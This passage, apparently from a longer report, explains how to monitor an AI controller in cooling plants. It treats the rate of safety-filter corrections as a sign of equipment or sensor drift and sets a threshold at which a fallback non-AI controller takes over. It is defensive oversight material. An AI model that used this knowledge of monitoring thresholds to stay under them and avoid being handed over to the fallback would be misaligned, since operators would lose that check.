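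Equipment also changes over time. In the cooling plants, heat exchangers gradually became dirty and sensors drifted, and then cleaning or recalibration changed the readings abruptly. CISA recommends monitoring for such drift and setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. A threshold on filter corrections is useful because corrections are more common than violations. If a filter corrected 1% of actions during the test, it should correct about three of the 288 actions in a day. If corrections were independent, twelve in one day would almost never happen by chance, so the fallback controller should take over while engineers find out what has changed.
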